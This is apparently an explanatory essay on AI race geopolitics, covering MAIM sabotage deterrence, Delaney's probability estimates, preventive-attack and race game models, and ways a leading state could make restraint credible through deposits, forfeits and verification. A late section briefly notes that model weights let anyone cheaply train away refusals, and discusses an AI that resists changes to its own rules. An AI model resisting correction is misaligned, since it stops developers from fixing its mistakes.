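Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI doing AI research entirely by itself is a usable red line. They also think threats can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. On whether rivals would know enough in time to act, they say that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most labs have poor security. They add that even a leader that ignored the threat would have to spend money protecting its project, which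 would slow it down, and that rivals would learn what it intended from its refusal to negotiate.

A blackout happens on a particular day, but AI may take over research gradually, which weakens the comparison with the power grid. If AI does 70% of a lab's research one year and 80% the next, a rival has no clear reason to attack in the second year rather than the first. But Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to destroying a whole industry. A few skilled hackers might be enough to delay one company for six months, so MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of hacking than of missile strikes.

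Katzke and Futerman think a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project or believe they can win. China, which is months behind and still trying to catch up, may believe it can win. In that case, the danger of a Chinese attack would grow if the American lead started to look permanent.

### Delaney's estimate

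Delaney splits MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the claims before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

On the first claim, Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, but Chinese experts are more sceptical than American ones that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. On the second, a government will take great risks to survive, but China may fear American retaliation or expect to catch up without an attack. On the third, China might offer to slow its own AI too, which would make it easier for the United States to back down. But the United States might carry on, using protected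 sites or spreading its training across many data centres.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The table shows how the result changes with other estimates:

| Estimates | China's attacks delay US AI | The US then backs down | The US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| First claim falls to 40% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Second claim falls to 30% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
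| Third claim rises to 90% | 42% | 38% | 4% |
| All three rise by ten points | 56% | 39% | 17% |
| All three fall by ten points | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so on these estimates the chance of that delay is 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. The outcome in the last column, which has a 17% chance, is the most dangerous because China has attacked successfully and the United States refuses to give in.

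Delaney justifies the multiplication by treating the claims as largely independent, but also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying doesn't require independence if each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true, but this is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Suppose China is equally likely to face a cautious president, who would back down 90% of the time, or a hawkish one, who would do so 30% of the time. China attacks 80% of the time under the cautious president and 40% under the hawkish one. The average chances that China attacks and that the president would back down are still both 60%. But most of China's attacks now happen under the president who tends to back down, so the third estimate should be 70%, and the final answer rises to 29%.

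The calculation also leaves out cases in which the threat of a Chinese attack is enough to persuade Washington not to race. The second claim would then be false even though MAIM had succeeded, so 25% may be too low. But 60% looks high for the second claim, since China would have to decide to attack and then do enough damage to delay the United States by six months.

### When an attack is most likely

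Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, do not estimate probabilities like Delaney's. They ask what would make a preventive attack more or less tempting, using four variables:

| Variable | Makes an attack more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Large, fast and lasting | Small, slow or easy to reverse |
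| Effectiveness of an attack | It would stop the rival for years | The rival has many protected data centres |
| Cost of an attack | The fighting would stay limited | It could lead to nuclear war |
| Future relations with the rival | War or extreme demands seem inevitable | The two sides could live together |

The first variable depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armies. Clark reads the paper as good news if AI remains a fairly normal technology, because countries that fall behind would have time to catch up. An attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, expect the changes to come quickly, and expect the first mover to stay ahead.

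A trailing country would find it hard to decide when to attack. An attack would be most effective early, before the leader had AI that could defend its data centres or help it retaliate. But the evidence of danger would also be weakest then, and by the time the danger was obvious, an attack might no longer work.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This fits their variables. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, and could use it to make an attack easier and more effective. It may also expect to lose its advantage when others catch up, like the leader in the earlier two-period example. So the leader may be more likely than its rivals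 to attack first.

That conclusion may be consistent with Delaney's 42%, because Delaney counts hacking and covert sabotage, which could do serious damage without starting a war. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, American officials who worry only about a Chinese attack on American AI are neglecting the greater danger, an American attack on Chinese AI after the United States has AGI.

### Racing instead of attacking

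Frightened rivals can also respond by developing AI faster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI carefully or speed up by doing less to reduce the risks. In the model, one of them will get AGI first.

- *A* is what the winner gets, and *B* is what the other country gets.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country beats a fast one. It is below 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
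- *c* is the harm to both countries if either of them speeds up, for example from an AI that nobody can control.

If the rival is careful, a country gains by speeding up when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival speeds up, a country always does better to speed up too, since it will suffer *c* anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 24, and the countries can expect:

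| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One speeds up | 74 for the fast one, 26 for the careful one | 44 for the fast one, −4 for the careful one |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 20 each |

With a harm of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful. With a harm of 40, each wants to be careful as long as the other is, so inspections that proved both were being careful could be enough to prevent a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof would not be enough, because a country would want to speed up even if it knew its rival was careful.

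But countries develop AI over many years, so they can punish cheating. Suppose two countries agree to be careful, and each will speed up permanently if it catches the other cheating. With a harm of 10, and leaving out profits made before AGI arrives, keeping the deal is worth 60. A country that cheats gets 74 if AGI arrives before its rival notices, and otherwise ends up in a race worth 50. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and inspectors catch cheating after a year, cheating is worth 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 50 = 52.4, so the deal holds. If inspectors take six years, cheating is worth about 61 and the deal fails. Even with one-year detection, the deal fails once the yearly chance of AGI exceeds about 42%, so a deal would be hardest to keep when AGI seemed close.

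The model also assumes that two fast projects are no more dangerous than one. If they were twice as dangerous, a harm of 40 would become 80 when both countries sped up, leaving each with −20. A country that stayed careful while its rival sped up would get −4, so it would be careful whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the outcome.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state can race or pause, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

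*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1.

*L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and σ is how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equal states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.76, and both race below it. Above about 2.2, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, both would prefer a joint pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.2 and 1.2.

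A state that is ahead may pause while the other races. Suppose *W* is 1, *C* is 1 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader should pause, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. The follower should race, because the pause gives it a better chance of overtaking. A cautious leader could therefore make racing more tempting for a rival that worries less about catastrophe.

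The argument for a moratorium depends on how a government compares catastrophe with defeat. A government that thinks losing to its rival would be almost as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero and should race. In the model, somebody can also win even when both states pause, so a "pause" is more like slow, careful development than a ban. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

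Neither of the models above lets a country attack, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) considers pre-emptive strikes. It starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Repeated rounds can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurt it in Root's, so neither result is a safe basis for policy on its own. But in all three models, cooperation is easier when countries fear AI itself more.

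### Making a rival's lead survivable

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects. A country can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive by reassuring its rival. Protection is expensive and may leave weak points. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, which may be hard after a cyberattack. Reassurance works only if the rival believes it. These methods can also conflict, because a country cannot both protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

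Supporters of MAIM want the projects to stay exposed. Delaney suggests they should favour data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor the projects.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would prefer the United States to protect itself by making its AI industry harder to disable and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They base this strategy on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster whatever happens and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. If the United States could survive a period in which China was ahead, it would have less reason to attack Chinese AI.

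Mazarr proposes something similar, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. Countries would have time to strengthen their defences if AI improves gradually and unevenly, as he expects, but not if there is an intelligence explosion lasting a few months.

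For China not to attack, though, it would have to believe that it could survive an American lead. If greater confidence halved Delaney's first estimate, from 70% to 35%, the chance of a damaging Chinese attack would fall from 42% to 21%. But China's confidence would depend partly on having missiles and submarines that the United States could not find, so American efforts to find them with AI would make an attack on American data centres more tempting.

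Protecting those data centres could also alarm China. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that some kinds of protection could look like a drastic escalation, because they would leave a rival without milder ways to interfere. Mueller thinks most protective measures would threaten others much less than new weapons would. He worries more that American companies will refuse to pay for the measures, since backup sites and tighter security would make their work less efficient.

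## Whether a promise of restraint would be believed

The leader could try to prevent an attack by promising never to threaten its rivals' survival. But a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promise, and would gain more from being believed. Either kind of leader would avoid a war if its rivals trusted it, but the aggressive one would also get to dominate them later.

It is harder for a country to prove restraint than to prove resolve. A country that mobilises its army at great expense shows that it cares about a dispute, because a country that cared less would probably not spend the money. But the country with the worst intentions may be willing to spend the most to have its promise of restraint believed. Patell and Guest, who study what the United States could do about this problem, think a believable promise would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the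 United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, and more feasible if rivals had doubts.

### How a promise can lose its force

A leader's current behaviour and the penalties it now faces may be poor guides to what it will do once it has a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty of $500 billion would hurt the United States much less than it would now if AI had made its economy ten times as large. Other countries would also be less able to punish it.

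The leading country's intentions may also change, which is called the type shift problem. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same president may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so no one can tell from an official's record how they would use it.

Both problems affected Russia's 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, which it made when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, Russia was much richer and better armed and had a different president, and it seized Crimea.

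### What a leader can prove by paying

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a state to back up its words at some cost to itself. It can tie its hands, so that it pays later if it breaks its word, or sink costs, by paying now. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more:

| Cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking |
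| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building an expensive research centre to share with rivals |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Running that centre every year |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third country |

In Patell and Guest's model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. A restrained leader gains nothing from using a decisive advantage against its rival. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

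Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war costs each side 10, domination is worth 50 to an aggressive leader, and the rival loses 100 if the leader tramples it. Peace, with the advantage unused, is worth 0 to both. The rival will attack unless the leader sends a convincing signal. The two leaders can then expect:

| | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, and the rival attacks | −10 | −10 |
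| Pays a sunk cost of 8 | −8 | 42, by trampling |
| Agrees to forfeit 40 if it tramples | 0 | 10, by trampling |
| Agrees to forfeit 60 if it tramples | 0 | 0, by holding back |

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50. The aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader bear such a cost. If a leader accepted a cost of 30, the rival should conclude that it was aggressive. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whether or not it uses its lead against anyone.

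A forfeit works if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 50 here. Both types of leader then agree to it and neither dominates the rival, so the rival does not need to know which type it faces.

A forfeit can reveal the aggressive leader only if that leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Suppose it would end up at −15 by holding back, because the rival would catch up and threaten it. If the forfeit is 70, it would end up at −20 by promising restraint and then trampling the rival. War now would leave it at −10, which is better than either, so it refuses to promise. The rival learns from the refusal that the leader is aggressive, but the two countries go to war.

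With a forfeit of 55, the same leader would make the promise and then break it, because trampling would leave it at −5, better than either alternative. The same forfeit would have stopped a leader that was only greedy, so fear raises the forfeit needed to make a promise believable.

In the model, the type shift problem arises when the rival believes the leader is restrained now but might turn aggressive. The rival should attack if the chance of that change is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which is 10% here. If two new presidents will take office before the advantage arrives, and each has a 6% chance of being aggressive, the combined chance is about 12%, so even a sincere promise would fail. A forfeit of 60 would still work because it would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless domination had become worth more than 60 by then.

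A public pledge is the most familiar way for the leading country to commit itself to restraint, but the penalty for breaking one is probably too small to make it believable. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because the United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

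Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over some territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but the participants were online volunteers judging a threat to fight, and sunk costs can be informative about threats even though they are useless in the restraint model.

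*Getting Your Message Across* examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War and argues that American officials believe such signals when the leaders sending them take political risks at home. If that is right, a president who forced a law against first strikes through a hostile Congress would be more convincing than one who gave a popular speech about peace.

### What the United States could do now

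Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Regular talks would let American officials renew their assurances as governments change, and find out whether China believed them or was considering an attack. But a government can give assurances it doesn't mean. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will trust actions over words when the two conflict. Chinese leaders would probably give American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites more weight than a speech about sovereignty.

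AI companies publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the systems respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help plan a disarming strike.

However, developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. Even a model that always obeyed the rule might help build a successor without it, or invent a sensor that the navy then used to hunt Chinese submarines.

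Delaney suggests a stricter rule, under which American AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to create AI without this safeguard. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to bind itself so tightly. It would have good reason to be, because developers could not correct their mistakes in an AI that resists changes to its own rules, so measures that reassured China could make the AI more dangerous to everyone.

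Patell and Guest also discuss chips that would prevent an AI from gaining certain dangerous abilities. These chips might take several years to develop, and a chip could hardly identify which scientific discoveries would later lead to weapons.

The government could also make a secret attack harder to order. Congress could close some gaps in the war-powers and covert-action laws, for example by setting a fixed deadline for reporting covert action and requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of AI-designed weapons from its normal secret reports to Congress, and declare that it would use such weapons only against an aggressor. The president could appoint officials with a long record of restraint to run these programmes.

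These rules would help mainly by creating more opportunities to object. A later president could cancel a Pentagon policy, and officials with a good record might behave differently once they had more power. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also backfire by convincing China that such weapons were about to arrive.

### Promises that would be harder to break

Ancient Greek states sometimes exchanged hostages during the Peloponnesian Wars (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). A side that broke a peace agreement could expect the other to kill the hostages it held. An AI leader could similarly back a promise of restraint by leaving something valuable in another country's hands.

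Patell and Guest favour computer chips as the deposit. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them through the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could keep using the chips while they stayed abroad, so it would not have to decide when to take them back. With a deposit of money, an aggressive leader could wait until it was repaid and attack the next day.

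Setting the amount is harder, because the deposit has to exceed what an aggressive leader expects to gain from domination, which could be enormous, and has to keep up with growth. A deposit worth 5% of the economy would be worth only about 0.3% after the economy had doubled four times. The United States could keep adding to it, but an aggressive government could stop. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but the threat of losing them seems unlikely to deter a government that could dominate the world.

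The leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying them as soon as the leader attacked the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. A small host might not dare to destroy them, since that would provoke a country that had just defeated a great power.

Another approach is to build weapons that can only defend. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in 1986. The weapon would fire only after automatically verifying that an enemy had attacked. A simpler version would stop working if it crossed into a rival's territory. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent an unauthorised launch, but those locks constrain only individual officers, because the government has the codes.

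This would reassure rivals only if most of the leader's weapons worked this way and rivals were sure that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements. The weapons would also have to resist deception from both sides, since the leader might fake an attack to unlock them and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A rule about where a weapon can go would be much easier to apply than one about who started a war, but a nuclear missile that could not enter China could not be used to retaliate against China.

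A purely defensive weapon can still help an attacker. If the side in the lead struck first by other means, an interceptor that hits only incoming missiles would stop its rival's retaliation. The most threatening part of an AI arsenal might therefore meet every test for an active shield.

The last of Patell and Guest's speculative ideas is automatic punishment. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival might fake evidence of a first strike to trigger the switch and shut down American defences. If officials could override the switch to prevent that, an aggressive president could override it too.

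### How rivals could check

China would need to know that the American AI systems it knew about could not or would not help the United States override its interests, and that no secret ones existed. Checking the known systems is hard because a model that refuses to help today may help after further training. Proving that there are no secret systems may require tracking large numbers of chips across the United States.

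Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors can tell them apart only by examining code, training data and how people use the system. Such inspections would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's army.

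Vaynman and Volpe want governments and companies to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate networks and different hardware. Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart in a similar way, when the superpowers put missiles in underground silos to survive an attack while civilian agencies kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that no country will get far ahead in AI. A country with a large lead would have less need for such an arrangement. Separating military from civilian AI would also do little about a civilian model that could design weapons.

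Researchers are studying how to find hidden AI projects, mostly to enforce treaties that limit AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for finding covert projects or monitoring known organisations and chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would work on a site the size of a single rack of computers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide its computers under the sea, and whether heat, noise or images would reveal them.

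These methods are more useful for detecting a new training project than for proving restraint. A leader that already had a dangerous model could run a few copies at a small site, and inspectors would also have to look for weapons those copies had designed. China could do some of its own checking by spying on American companies, which might reassure it without a treaty. But spies who could inspect a model might also steal it.

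### How much belief is enough

The leader's promise of restraint only has to be believable enough that attacking looks worse to rivals than waiting. Patell and Guest think this is much more achievable than complete trust, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to dominate anyone.

In the earlier example, a rival attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance that the leader will trample it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that it would use that advantage to trample the rival. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If American measures lowered the 60% estimate to just under 40%, the rival would not attack. A rival that was certain that a decisive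 advantage was possible and that the United States would get it would need to be more than 90% sure of American restraint to hold off.

The model also assumes that an attack is certain to stop the leader. If an attack had a 50% chance of success, the rival would attack only if it put the danger above 20%, and in this example it would not attack even without a promise.

Rivals are also more likely to accept a promise of restraint if they expect the lead to be temporary. China might accept a promise it trusted for only five years if it expected to catch up in four. A deposit that the United States could reclaim on a fixed date would then be enough, and the two governments could use the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

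But doubts about the technology can disappear suddenly. If a breakthrough convinced the rival that the first two conditions were nearly certain to hold, its estimate of the danger would jump from just under 10% to almost 40%, even if its opinion of American intentions stayed the same. The United States would then need much stronger measures at once, but the strongest ones, such as tamper-proof chips and weapons, would take years to develop. Partial credibility is therefore more useful during a slow advance than during an intelligence explosion.

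### Doubts about restraint

Delaney thinks a credible promise could help "on the margin", but finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. This is a strong objection to pledges and laws. Deposits and locked weapons are meant to answer it, but a leader strong enough to defeat China might also be strong enough to recover the deposit or build new weapons. Only removing the leader's ability to trample its rivals would fully answer Delaney, and nobody yet knows how to do that without giving up much of what makes advanced AI valuable.

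Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They expect countries to accept inspections only if the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust.

The two approaches have something in common, since a data centre that a rival can destroy is like a deposit that the leader can lose. Mueller argues that being vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough harm to deter bad behaviour. A rival might believe this while the leader still depended on a few large data centres, but not after the leader had learned to defend them. Mazarr also thinks there is too little trust between the United States and China for promises alone to solve the problem. He still favours making them as a basis for further agreements, and would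 have the United States show restraint in how it uses each new AI capability. China would then have a record to judge before the advantage became decisive.

Some Americans will object to any concessions to their country's adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a war with a power like China would be extremely costly even if the United States won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than trying harder to build forces that could win a nuclear war.

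That reply is convincing if the United States does not intend to trample anyone, because the leader loses nothing to a forfeit as long as it keeps its promise and no false alarm triggers the penalty. Some of the other measures would harm even a restrained leader. A ban on AI research that might lead to weapons could also block new medicines, and locked weapons might fail in a real attack. Rivals could also use the threat of war to demand more than respect for their survival, such as American concessions over Taiwan. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit the promises to reasonable demands.

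A government may also dislike being bound. Reiter argues that states avoid binding commitments, and that Cold War leaders usually kept their options open because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. A promise of restraint carries less of that danger because it commits a state to peace. But it would still limit what a president could do if China built a dangerous AI of its own, and RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy calls for keeping such options for now.
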